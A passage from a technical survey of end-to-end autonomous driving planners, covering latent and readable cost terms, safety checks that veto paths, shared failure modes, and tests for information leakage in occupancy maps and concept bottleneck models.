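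*Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents LAW, which uses the same kind of future prediction and comes in versions with and without perception tasks. On nuScenes, the version with perception tasks did better, with a collision rate of 0.19% against 0.30%. The two versions also have different encoders, so the perception tasks may not account for the whole gap.

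The label-free LAW still scored slightly higher overall than PARA-Drive (84.6 against 84.0) on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates each planned path for a few seconds among recorded traffic that does not react. LAW stayed on the drivable area more often (95.4 against 92.4) and made more progress. Despite its higher total, it was weaker on both collision-related safety measures, scoring lower on avoiding at-fault collisions (96.4 against 97.9) and on keeping a time margin before a potential collision (88.7 against 93.0).

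### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later planners have raised the scores further. *WorldRFT* (2025) criticises LAW and SSR for coarse planning, and *World4Drive* (2025) addresses this by generating several candidate paths, predicting the latent future that follows each and selecting one. *Latent-WAM* (2026) beat earlier label-free planners by 3.2 points on NAVSIM's extended score. In *GGDriver* (2026), the planner rechecks the parts of the camera image along each candidate path, which raised its score for staying on the drivable area by 6.0 points and its collision score by 0.5.

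A model can drive well by current benchmarks without readable outputs, and it no longer needs perception labels to reach a leading average score. The clearest evidence comes from *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), in which Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained a planner called TransFuser with and without perception tasks. Its extended NAVSIM score was 83.6 with them and 82.6 without. The researchers then trained the encoder to match the features of large pretrained vision models. With the best of five such models, the two versions nearly tied, at 89.3 and 89.1. With the worst, the version without perception tasks fell further behind, scoring 86.4 against 88.8. The tasks therefore mainly protected against a poor choice of vision model.

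The final planner, which had no perception tasks, reached 92.3, the highest score in the comparison. Much of its lead came from progress along the route. DriveFuture scored lower overall but did better at avoiding at-fault collisions (98.8 against 98.3) and staying within the drivable area (99.1 against 96.8).

Perception labels can still help in harder conditions. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) trained planners with a segmentation model as a teacher. This improved six planners by 0.3 to 1.0 points on a NAVSIM test that starts the car from disturbed positions. A detection-based teacher improved DrivoR by 1.4 points but made four other planners worse. The researchers discard the teachers and auxiliary heads after training.

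Most of these results come from open-loop tests or short simulations. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) applied PARA-Drive's design to closed-loop driving on 220 short CARLA routes. They dropped every auxiliary task except object detection because the others had no demonstrable benefit in initial tests.

Holtz and colleagues also applied a form of the switch-off test to the latent grid. They kept the weights fixed and hid the outermost fifth of the cells on each side from part of the planner. The share of routes it completed successfully rose from 36% to 41%, so the planner had been using those cells, and they had made its driving worse. Retraining with the mask and a coarser grid raised success to 57%, while the open-loop path error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect that the planner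 had memorised landmarks that coincided with certain manoeuvres in training. Accurate object boxes would not have revealed that dependence, because the planner never received them.

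## Planners that score or veto paths using readable predictions

PARA-Drive's planner does not receive the readable outputs, but other planners use them to compare paths before choosing one. If a pedestrian appears in the occupancy map, the planner gives every path through that spot a worse score, and the car may take a different one. How much the map constrains the car depends on what else the planner uses to compare paths.

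These planners generate a set T of candidate paths, compute a cost for each and select the cheapest:

τ* = argmin_{τ ∈ T} Σ_k w_k·C_k(τ)

Each C_k is one kind of cost, such as collision risk, discomfort or lost progress, and w_k is its weight. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) uses the equivalent rule for scores, picking the highest-scoring path from a fixed list.

For a safety argument, the most important thing to know about each term in a planner's score is whether a known formula computes it from a readable output or a network predicts it from latent features.

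### One changed cell and one unreadable cost

Suppose the car approaching the delivery van has three candidate paths. It can keep its speed, pass further to the left or brake. The collision cost is ten times the highest occupancy probability among the cells a path crosses. The other readable costs cover discomfort, lost progress and leaving the lane.

| Path | Highest occupancy | Other readable costs | Total | Total after pedestrian cell rises to 0.7 | Total with unreadable term added |
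|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Pass on the left | 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brake | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At first the map gives a 10% chance that the pedestrian will be in the lane when the car arrives, and keeping speed scores best. If a tester raises that one cell to 70% and changes nothing else, the planner brakes. The planner switches to braking at 30%, a threshold anyone can calculate from the scoring weights.

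Suppose the planner also adds a cost that a network predicts from latent features, and this lowers the cost of keeping speed by 5, to 2, perhaps because drivers in the training recordings rarely braked beside parked vans. The car then keeps its speed, although the map shows a 70% probability of a pedestrian in its path.

The path still depends on the cell, since the car brakes once the probability exceeds 0.8. A tester who sets the cell to 1 would see the car brake and might conclude that the map constrains the planner, even though the unreadable term has raised the braking threshold from 0.3 to 0.8. If the discount were larger than 7, no occupancy value would make the car brake.

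Limiting the size of the unreadable term restores part of the guarantee. If the term stays between −U and U, it can change the difference between two paths' scores by at most 2U. When the pedestrian's cell is at 1, keeping speed scores 7 worse than braking on the readable terms alone, so the planner cannot prefer keeping speed if U is below 3.5. Developers can enforce this limit in code without interpreting the latent features.

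### The Neural Motion Planner's cost volume

The Neural Motion Planner's entire cost is unreadable in this sense. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, which was first presented in 2019. The network takes ten laser scans and a detailed road map. One branch outputs boxes around vehicles and forecasts of their movement. Another outputs a cost volume, a grid that gives the cost of being at each place at each moment. The planner samples paths that the car could physically drive, adds up the grid values along each one and picks the path with the lowest total.

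The model outputs the boxes alongside the cost volume, and deleting them would not change any path. Engineers can plot the cost volume and see high values around another car. But the values are unlabelled, so a high cost might reflect a vehicle, a kerb or a habit of the human drivers.

No one can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so Zeng and colleagues train the volume by comparing paths:

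L_plan = max_i Σ_t [ĉ_t − c_{i,t} + d_{i,t} + γ_{i,t}]₊

Here ĉ_t is the cost of the human driver's position at time t, and c_{i,t} is the cost of the position on sampled path i at the same time. The distance between the two positions is d_{i,t}, and γ_{i,t} is a penalty applied if the sampled path breaks a traffic rule or hits a vehicle. The brackets replace negative values with zero. If a sampled position is two metres from the human's and hits a car, its loss is zero only when its cost is at least 2 + γ higher than that of the human's position.

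On recorded drives in North American cities, 0.78% of the planned paths hit another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.72% for a network that imitated human paths directly. Zeng and colleagues also tried a hand-made cost computed from the boxes, with the same path sampler, and its collision rate was 2.21%. The hand-made cost was crude, with only three levels (0 for road the car could take, 255 inside a box and 100 everywhere else), so its higher collision rate is weak evidence against readable costs.

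The paper's ablation shows that even training the model to predict boxes had little effect on collisions. Without the penalty γ, the collision rate was 1.42% when the model trained on planning alone and 1.40% when it also trained on detection. Adding γ to the version trained on both tasks cut the rate to 0.78%. Training on detection did reduce traffic violations, from 3.85% to 3.26%.

### Costs computed from occupancy in P3 and MP3

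Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), a group that included several of the Neural Motion Planner's researchers, warned in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* that the earlier planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts" because separate branches produce them. Their model, P3, computes its collision cost from the readable occupancy map.

P3 predicts the probability that vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians will occupy each 0.4-metre cell, every half-second for five seconds. It also predicts where road users may be hidden from view. The collision cost is

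f_o(τ) = Σ_t Σ_c [w_c·o_c(τ, t, 0) + w_cv·o_c(τ, t, λ)·v(τ, t)]

For each class c, o_c(τ, t, 0) is the highest occupancy probability under the car's outline at time t. The second term takes the highest probability under the outline widened by a margin λ and multiplies it by the car's speed v. Passing a pedestrian at half the speed halves that term, so the planner favors slowing down near places where someone might be.

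The remaining cost terms cover comfort, traffic rules and progress. P3 computes them from the path, the supplied road map, the traffic-light states and the route. No latent feature enters the cost, so the laser data can influence the choice of path only through occupancy. In the Neural Motion Planner, the laser data can influence that choice without passing through the readable predictions.

P3 also has no confidence threshold between perception and planning. UniAD's tracker discards a new object that scores 0.39, but in P3 a pedestrian with an occupancy probability of 0.2 still raises the cost of every path through her position.

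Sadat and colleagues compared P3 with the Neural Motion Planner and with PLT, an earlier planner that computes collision costs from the forecast paths of detected vehicles.

| Planner | Source of the collision cost | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Collisions within 5 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Motion Planner | Latent features | 0.72 | 5.22 |
| PLT | Detections and forecasts | 0.40 | 2.94 |
| P3 | Readable occupancy | 0.17 | 1.78 |

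Both planners with readable costs collided less often than the free-form one. Zeng and colleagues found the reverse with their three-level cost. The result also makes the PARA-Drive experiments harder to interpret, because planners there did much worse when they received only readable outputs than when they received queries. Those planners were networks that had to learn what a box or an occupied cell meant for the path, whereas PLT and P3 have collision costs built in.

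Readability may not explain the whole gap. Sadat and colleagues point out that P3 checks the car's full outline, while the Neural Motion Planner checks only its centre point. P3 also made about 13% less progress along the route, and slower driving avoids some collisions. Sadat and colleagues then ran 80 simulated scenes in which vehicles emerged from hidden positions on conflicting routes. P3 collided in 9.8% of them, and a version that planned from detections and forecast paths collided in 18.5%, so the kind of readable output matters too.

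Training P3 backpropagates the planning loss into the occupancy network. This joint training may alter the occupancy map in ways that improve the planned paths, so developers need to measure the map's accuracy afterward.

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) extends the approach to driving without a detailed road map. Its model predicts the drivable area, the lanes the car may use and the intersections, each with a measure of uncertainty. The planner scores paths directly from these predictions, so a wrong lane prediction can change the path. A separate camera system supplies the traffic-light states.

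MP3 calculates future occupancy from present occupancy and predicted movement, which lets a tester trace a forecast back to its origin. Suppose a cell beside the van contains a pedestrian with probability 0.8, and the model gives a 75% chance that she will step into the neighbouring road cell. The probability that flows into the road cell is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If a cyclist might also enter that cell with probability 0.1, its occupancy becomes

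1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.1) = 0.64

If the car brakes because of this cell, the log shows that most of the probability came from the pedestrian. The calculation treats the two movements as independent, which may be wrong when road users react to each other.

QuAD (2024), a later planner from Waabi, computes occupancy only at the points its candidate paths would reach. This saves computing time and keeps the collision cost readable, but it leaves the log without a complete map. To find out what the model would have predicted elsewhere, a tester has to query those places separately.

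### Learned costs added to readable ones

Like the planner in the worked example, some designs combine a readable cost with a learned one. The planner in *Driving in the Occupancy World* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) penalises paths that overlap or come close to predicted road users, or that leave the predicted road. It adds these penalties to a learned cost map, which a network predicts from latent features. The learned cost map follows ST-P3 (2022), an earlier camera-based planner.

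After selecting the lowest-cost path, the model encodes it as a query that attends to the latent bird's-eye-view features, and predicts the final path from the result. The planner may therefore not have computed the cost of the path the car follows. Training penalises final paths that cross occupied cells, but the described design does not limit how far the last step can move a path during driving. As with OccNet's last step, a safety argument would need such a limit or a later check. The check could recompute the readable costs for the final path and revert to the selected path if the cost has risen too far.

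### DrivoR's predicted sub-scores

More recent scorers often omit boxes and occupancy. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, January 2026) presents DrivoR, which compresses the images from four cameras into 64 latent vectors. One network uses these vectors to generate 64 candidate paths. A second network uses the finished paths and the same vectors to predict six sub-scores for each path: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction, keeping a time margin before a collision, comfort and progress.

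The scorer learns to predict the correct sub-scores, which a program calculates from the true positions of other road users. On the road, only the scorer's predictions are available, so the planner combines the predicted sub-scores for each path and takes the path with the highest total.

These sub-scores affect the car's path. When Kirby and colleagues changed the sub-scores' weights without retraining the model, it drove more cautiously, with better safety and comfort scores but less progress. Selecting among candidate paths also improved DrivoR's score on its NAVSIM validation set, from 80.1 out of 100 with one candidate to 90.0 with 64. A version that predicted only a total score reached 88.2, so predicting readable components didn't reduce performance.

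*Driving on Memory* (2026) shows how strongly the sub-scores can control a car. In a version of DrivoR without cameras, the scorer often selected a stationary path, and the car never set off. Using only the progress sub-score raised the driving score from 0.5 to 11.6, but the same change did not help the version with cameras.

How the sub-scores combine also affects which path a planner chooses. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM's formula, which multiplies the safety terms by a weighted average of the others, so one violation reduces the total to zero. If a planner applies this formula to predicted scores, a fast path with a no-collision score of 0.2 and perfect scores elsewhere gets 0.2, while a slower path with a no-collision score of 0.95 and an average of 0.7 for the rest gets 0.67. Good progress cannot make up for a low safety score as easily as it can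 in a sum. However, because the fast path's predicted score is 0.2 rather than zero, the planner could still choose it if every alternative scored lower.

As safety evidence, a sub-score differs from a box because it describes a path rather than the street. A reviewer can't tell from a no-collision score of 0.98 for driving past the van whether the scorer predicted that the pedestrian would wait or did not represent her at all. The scorer computes the score from the same kind of latent features used to compute a free-form cost volume.

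But a sub-score has a definite meaning, unlike a free-form cost, so developers can test it. They can take all candidate paths with a no-collision score above 0.95 and use labelled recordings to count how many would have hit something. Each frame supplies 64 paths to check, although paths from the same frame are too similar to count as independent tests. The result would be evidence of how well the scorer recognises dangerous paths, but not of which cues it uses. Developers continue to build on the design, and *RiSE-Drive* (November 2026) uses DrivoR as its baseline.

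### DRiF's risk map

The planner in DRiF does not use the model's risk map, though such a map seems a natural input for a path scorer. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one head to predict the map and another to predict the path. Both heads take the same bird's-eye-view features, as in PARA-Drive, so changing the map cannot change the path. The paths in the published pictures avoid high-risk areas, which can happen because both heads learned from the same features.

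The map affects training through a loss on pairs of places. Safety rules generate the pairs and specify which place in each is riskier. The loss for each pair is max(0, m − y(r_i − r_j)), where r_i and r_j are the predicted risks, m is a margin, and y is 1 if place i is riskier and −1 if place j is. Only the difference between the two predicted risks matters, so adding 10 to the whole map would not change the loss. A value of 0.8 is therefore not a collision probability, and a developer who wanted to reject paths above some risk level would have to calibrate the map first.

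With four input frames, DRiF collided on 35 of 220 simulated routes (15.9%), while TF++, the strongest earlier planner in the comparison, collided on 50 (22.7%). DRiF's advantage depended on having several frames. With a single frame, it collided on 25.5% of routes and TF++ on 20.5%. The risk task is also very important to how DRiF learns. Removing it from the four-frame version cut the share of successful routes from 76% to 45%. That stage of training already left out detection, so the risk task was the only one concerned with moving road users.

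### Rejecting paths that conflict with predicted objects

*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) comes close to vetoing paths that it predicts will lead to a collision, rather than just making them less attractive. It generates several paths for the car along with forecasts for other road users, and sets a path's score to zero if the path hits one of the forecast objects. The planner then takes the highest-scoring path.

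This rule makes the choice of path depend on readable forecasts. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, it lowered the average collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08%, and the rate at three seconds from 0.30% to 0.18%, with almost no change in path error. With about 6,000 planned paths, the three-second improvement means roughly seven fewer paths with a collision. Under the same scoring, UniAD's occupancy correction raised its average collision rate from 0.25% to 0.61%.

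If every candidate path hits something, every score is zero, and the published rule has no fallback braking manoeuvre. Like the cost-based planners above, it can't choose a safe path if none of the candidates is safe.

InterFuser (2022) applies its safety check in a hand-written controller. Its network outputs waypoints and a readable map of nearby objects. The controller steers along the waypoints and uses the object map only to limit the car's speed. The map can therefore make the car brake for a pedestrian but not steer around them.

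Mosaic separates planning from checking more completely, and its tests show how much a check can contribute. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combine a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with a partly learned one, FlowDrive*. A shared check assumes that other road users will keep their present velocity and rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring function selects from the paths that remain. If both planners' paths fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². (NVIDIA also arbitrates between two driving stacks in its production system.)

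Le Large and colleagues ran 1,118 simulated scenarios in which other vehicles could react to the car.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| Both planners, no check | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 25 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's check | 15 |
| Both planners with Mosaic's check | 16 |

The headline reduction in collisions, from 25 to 16, is the difference between a weak check and a stronger one. Each original planner already braked for a predicted collision, but only when the car was moving slower than 5 m/s, and it braked at only 4.05 m/s². The fall from 40 to 16 is a fairer measure of what checking contributes. Combining the planners improved the overall driving score but did not reduce collisions further.

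Harder braking probably accounts for part of the gain. A car at speed v travels 2v in two seconds and needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop at deceleration a. If a stationary obstacle triggers the check two seconds ahead, the car can stop in time only when v is at most 4a. That limit is 58 km/h at the original braking rate and 115 km/h at Mosaic's, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. Le Large and colleagues changed the speed range and the braking rate together, so their results do not separate the two effects.

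The check rarely had to stop the car. Both planners failed it in 197 of 166,806 time steps, or 0.12%. When one planner proposed an unsafe path, the other usually had an acceptable one.

The planners in Mosaic receive a list of surrounding objects instead of detecting them in camera images. The experiment therefore shows that a check can catch bad plans when it has such a list. It does not test what happens when a pedestrian is missing from the list, which could occur in an end-to-end driving model because the list would come from the model's own perception.

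### When the planner and the check miss the same pedestrian

Suppose the pedestrian wears a dark coat and stands against the dark side of the van. The encoder produces nearly the same features as it would for an empty road. The planner and the occupancy head both use these features, so the planner keeps its speed and the occupancy head gives her cell a probability of 0.02. The check then approves the path. The planner and the check agree because of the same encoder error, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the path is safe.

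Separate accuracy figures for a planner and its check don't show how often both will miss the same pedestrian. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. If the check misses half of the pedestrians that the planner misses, both miss the same person one time in two thousand, which is 500 times as often.

SparseDrive has this limitation. It feeds front-camera features directly into the planner, partly because its object detection misses some obstacles. The planner may respond to an undetected obstacle, but the rescoring rule cannot, because it only checks paths against detected objects. The collision monitor that missed a bus failed for the same reason, because UniAD had not detected the bus.

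A separate encoder removes only one shared cause of failure. Two networks that use the same camera can both fail in low sun, and two trained on the same labels can both miss an object that the labellers left out. Checks can also share a faulty forecast. Of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions, Le Large and colleagues attribute four to perception noise and to the assumption, shared by every configuration with that check, that road users keep a constant velocity. They attribute ten to unavoidable situations in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin in a collision, and two to wrongly assigned fault.

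A check based on a different sensor, such as laser returns that never pass through the camera network, shares fewer causes of failure with the planner. But the two will disagree more often, and the system needs a rule for which to follow. Sadat and colleagues raise this problem about the separate fail-safe systems that companies use to back up their main perception. If the check always overrides the planner, false detections will cause unnecessary braking, which can lead to a rear-end collision.

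A check that shares the planner's features can still be useful. In the NeuroNCAP tests, a braking rule of this kind helped when UniAD and VAD planned paths into vehicles they had detected. Such a check protects against planning errors far better than against perception errors, so a safety argument should include it only as protection against planning errors.

Developers can measure how well the check covers the planner's failures by collecting planned paths that would have hit a labelled road user and counting how many the check rejects. If it rejects 140 out of 200, it misses 30% of those failures, even if its detector finds 99% of all pedestrians. Developers can then sort the 60 approved paths by cause to see how many involved an object missing from the readable output and how many involved a wrong forecast for an object that was there.

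## Checking whether a readable output carries hidden information

A planner that receives only a readable output can still use information that people don't see in it. Suppose the occupancy map is the planner's only information about the street, and the pedestrian's cell reads 0.91 when the road is dry and 0.97 when it is wet. An engineer sees an occupied cell both times. But the planner receives the exact values, and it may learn to brake earlier at 0.97 because the human drivers in the recordings braked earlier on wet roads.

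A readable output has leakage when it carries information beyond its label that a later stage can use. Removing every bypass path does not prevent leakage, because the extra information is in the output itself.

The leak in this example would usually make the car safer, because the planner can start braking earlier on a wet road. At 50 km/h, a car stops in about 14 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and in about 24 metres if it brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet one, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. But the developers never specified that occupancy should indicate the weather, so their tests of the map don't check whether it does so reliably. If the van half hides the pedestrian, her cell might read 0.91 on a wet road. A planner that uses this value as a sign of a dry road could start braking 14 metres away and hit her at about 33 km/h, even though the map correctly showed her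 cell as occupied.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have mostly studied leakage in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Another identifies bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. Both have the form

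ĉ = g(x)

t̂ = f(ĉ)

where x is the image, ĉ the predicted concepts and t̂ the predicted answer. In a driving model, x would be the sensor data, ĉ the occupancy map and t̂ the planned path.

Write c for the true concepts and t for the correct answer. L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_T the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_T(f(c), t). In training, f receives only true concepts.
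- Sequential: g trains in the same way, and then f minimises L_T(f(g(x)), t), so it learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: f and g together minimise L_T(f(g(x)), t) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

The joint loss has the same form as L_plan + λ·L_aux in an end-to-end driving model. Training with this loss also pushes g to adjust the concepts so that they help f, whether or not the adjustment fits their labels. On the bird task, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, the independent model 24.0%, and a standard network without a concept layer 17.5%.

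A bottleneck can make a model more robust. When Koh and colleagues gave each species a new kind of background, the joint bottleneck's error was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for the standard network. A bottleneck also lets a tester change a predicted concept and see how the answer changes. Correcting two concepts in the X-ray models cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

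Koh and colleagues point out that such edits do nothing if the concepts are only auxiliary outputs, as in PARA-Drive. A bypass path from the image to the answer, which they call a side channel, also keeps a tester from isolating the effect of one concept.

### Experiments that revealed leakage

A model limited to its concepts should do badly when it has only one. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this by training X-ray models with a single concept each. For comparison, they gave a predictor the concept's true value, as a radiologist had recorded it. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their concept layers must have passed on more than the concept. With all ten concepts, the predictor given true values had an error of 0.16, against 0.42 for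 the jointly trained model.

The sequential and independent models in that experiment performed much more like the predictor given true values. This result suggested that a developer could prevent leakage by training the concept layer first, without reference to the final task.

However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, also found leakage in sequential training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits. One network learned to output the probabilities that a digit was a four and that it was a five. They then froze that network and trained a second one to decide from those two numbers whether the digit was odd or even. The correct labels for both concepts were always "no", so a predictor using them could only guess and get 50% right, but the second network got 69% right.

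This happens because a predicted probability depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so a small difference in the probability can help identify the digit. The same could happen in driving even if the perception network isn't trained on a planning loss. Reflections on a wet road may change the occupancy readings slightly, and a planner trained afterwards can learn to use the change. Freezing the perception network therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

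Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a model with a missing concept. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the concept layer had yes/no labels for only two of them. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Those two labels allow an AUC of at most 0.875, and a network using the true labels reached that limit. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two concept values also encoded the third number.

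Occupancy labels have missing concepts too. They don't include road friction, a pedestrian's glance or a driver's hand signal, all of which could help the planner. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how complete a set of concepts is with

C = I(t; c) / I(t; c, x)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is 1, the concepts contain everything in the image that helps to predict the answer. The further it falls below 1, the more the model can gain from leakage or a side channel.

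In one illustration, a classifier has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. It can still tell them apart if the concept network assigns "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher probability for dogs. A person reading these outputs would see both concepts as present in both animals.

Training for accurate concepts doesn't penalise hidden information much. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which contains no other information. It treats turning each concept into a 0 or 1 as an ad hoc way of limiting the extra information. An accuracy test of an occupancy map likewise gives evidence of sufficiency but hardly any of minimality.

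### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(t; ĉ | c) = H(t | c) − H(t | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Two classifiers are trained to estimate the two terms. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. If the second predicts better, the predicted concepts contain information about the answer that the true concepts lack.

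Suppose the road is wet in half of the frames in which the pedestrian's cell is occupied, and the driver always brakes early on wet roads and late on dry ones. The true label is "occupied" in all of these frames, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about when the driver brakes. If the reading is always 0.91 on one kind of road and 0.97 on the other, it removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. If the readings for wet and dry roads overlapped, the leakage would be smaller.

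Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings, but some were negative, which the true value cannot be. The estimates also depended on the type of classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. A near-zero estimate from a small test set or a poor classifier is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaks.

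*CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score called concept-to-label leakage, or CTL, for each concept:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; t) − I(c_i; t)] / H(t))

It then averages the scores over all concepts. In the wet-road example, the single cell would score 1, the maximum. But an occupancy map may have 40,000 cells, and averaging over them could hide strong leakage in a few. The score also treats each concept separately, so it can miss a signal that appears only when a later stage compares two values, as in the cat and dog example. Makonnen and colleagues' measure uses the concepts together and can capture such a signal if the classifier learns to find it.

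Low leakage can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists these CTL scores for four designs:

| Design | CTL |
|---|---|
| CBM, the standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 |
| CEM, which represents each concept as a vector | 0.0982 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 |

ECBM has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A driving model whose planner ignores the occupancy map could score well on leakage for the same reason. A developer should therefore show that the plan depends on the readable output before measuring what hidden information that output carries.

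A good leakage score doesn't show that a readable output is accurate. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes cases where a concept layer misrepresents its concepts without leaking, and others where the layer is faithful but the next stage still uses leaked information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage that are easier to interpret than an information score. In the first, the researchers shuffle the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies only on that meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a ten-class image dataset. In the second, they replace the model's predicted concepts with the true ones and see whether accuracy drops. Their own model showed no leakage in either test. An existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final stage could recover the class from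 continuous concept scores.

### Whether leakage can be harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage throws away useful information. In one experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a model limited to those concepts identified 47.6% of the species correctly, while a model that also had 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3%.

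The larger model also used its labelled concepts in much the same way as the limited one. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. An average of 4.31 were the same, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the limited model. He achieved this overlap by adding a loss that penalised wrong answers after all the concepts had been set to their true values. Without that loss, the overlap was 2.01.

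This is a good reason for developers to give a planner more than boxes and occupancy, but it is less useful as a safety argument. The 500 extra values can bypass the labelled concepts, and even if the model uses those concepts to a similar extent on average, that doesn't limit how the extra values affect its output in a particular scene. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that safety concerns about shortcuts are legitimate, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

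Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, dispute previously proposed conditions for harmless leakage. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount even when those conditions hold almost exactly. For example, suppose a model's boxes place pedestrians two metres too far away on wet roads, and the planner has learned to subtract two metres when a latent feature indicates rain. If an engineer corrects the box, the planner still subtracts two metres and places the pedestrian two metres too close.

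Verghese and colleagues are especially concerned with corrections to only some concepts, since a person can't check hundreds of them. The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga used reduced the harm from correcting every concept, but it did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Adding a second loss, which penalises any correction that makes the answer worse, greatly reduced that harm while preserving accuracy. If a laser-based check overwrites a few cells of a driving system's occupancy map, those are partial corrections too, so developers should test combinations of overwritten cells.

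### Rounding a map or replacing it with the truth

The simplest leakage test for an occupancy map is to round every cell to 0 or 1 before the map reaches the planner. As in the switch-off test, the tester then compares the paths planned with and without the change. In the wet-road example, 0.91 and 0.97 would both reach the planner as 1.

A second test replaces the predicted map with the true one, made from labels. This also removes signals that rounding would keep.

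| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Round the map | Same paths | The planner did not need the decimals in these drives |
| Round the map | Different paths | The planner uses the decimals, as confidence, leaked information or both |
| Use the true map | Better driving | The planner uses the map, and errors in it matter |
| Use the true map | Little change | The errors did not matter in these drives, or the planner hardly uses the map |
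| Use the true map | Worse driving | The planner relied on extra information, or training never exposed it to such a clean map |

If a planner drives worse on a rounded map, that alone doesn't prove leakage. A reading of 0.2 may reflect real uncertainty about whether someone is standing beside the van, and a cautious planner should take that into account. Rounding the reading to 0 removes a reason to slow down.

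A tester can check whether a difference in occupancy readings reflects a difference in risk by measuring how often the cells are actually occupied under each condition. Suppose cells that read 0.91 on dry roads and 0.97 on wet roads are both occupied 95% of the time, so the difference in readings doesn't reflect a difference in risk. The tester can set both readings to 0.95, leave the uncertain cells unchanged and run the planner again. If the braking point moves, the planner was using the difference for something other than occupancy.

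Rounding can also miss leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts could capture more about the data than one might expect, and an occupancy map has far more yes/no values. If a model learned in joint training to mark four cells in a distant corner as occupied whenever the road was wet, the signal would survive rounding. On a map of 40,000 cells, those errors would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Replacing the predicted map with the true one, which would have zeros in that corner, would remove the signal.

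The worse performance in the last row of the table also has two explanations. When Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model with a very low weight on the concepts, replacing its predictions with the true values slightly increased the error. They attribute this to concepts that had drifted from their labels. But a planner trained on values such as 0.91 may also respond badly to an exact 1 simply because it has never received one. The tester can reduce this problem by entering a typical value for "occupied", such as 0.94, instead of 1. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues similarly used values near the top or bottom of the range that the model produced in training.

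OccNet's collision rate barely changed in this kind of replacement test. The test is more informative on drives where the map has an error near the car's path.

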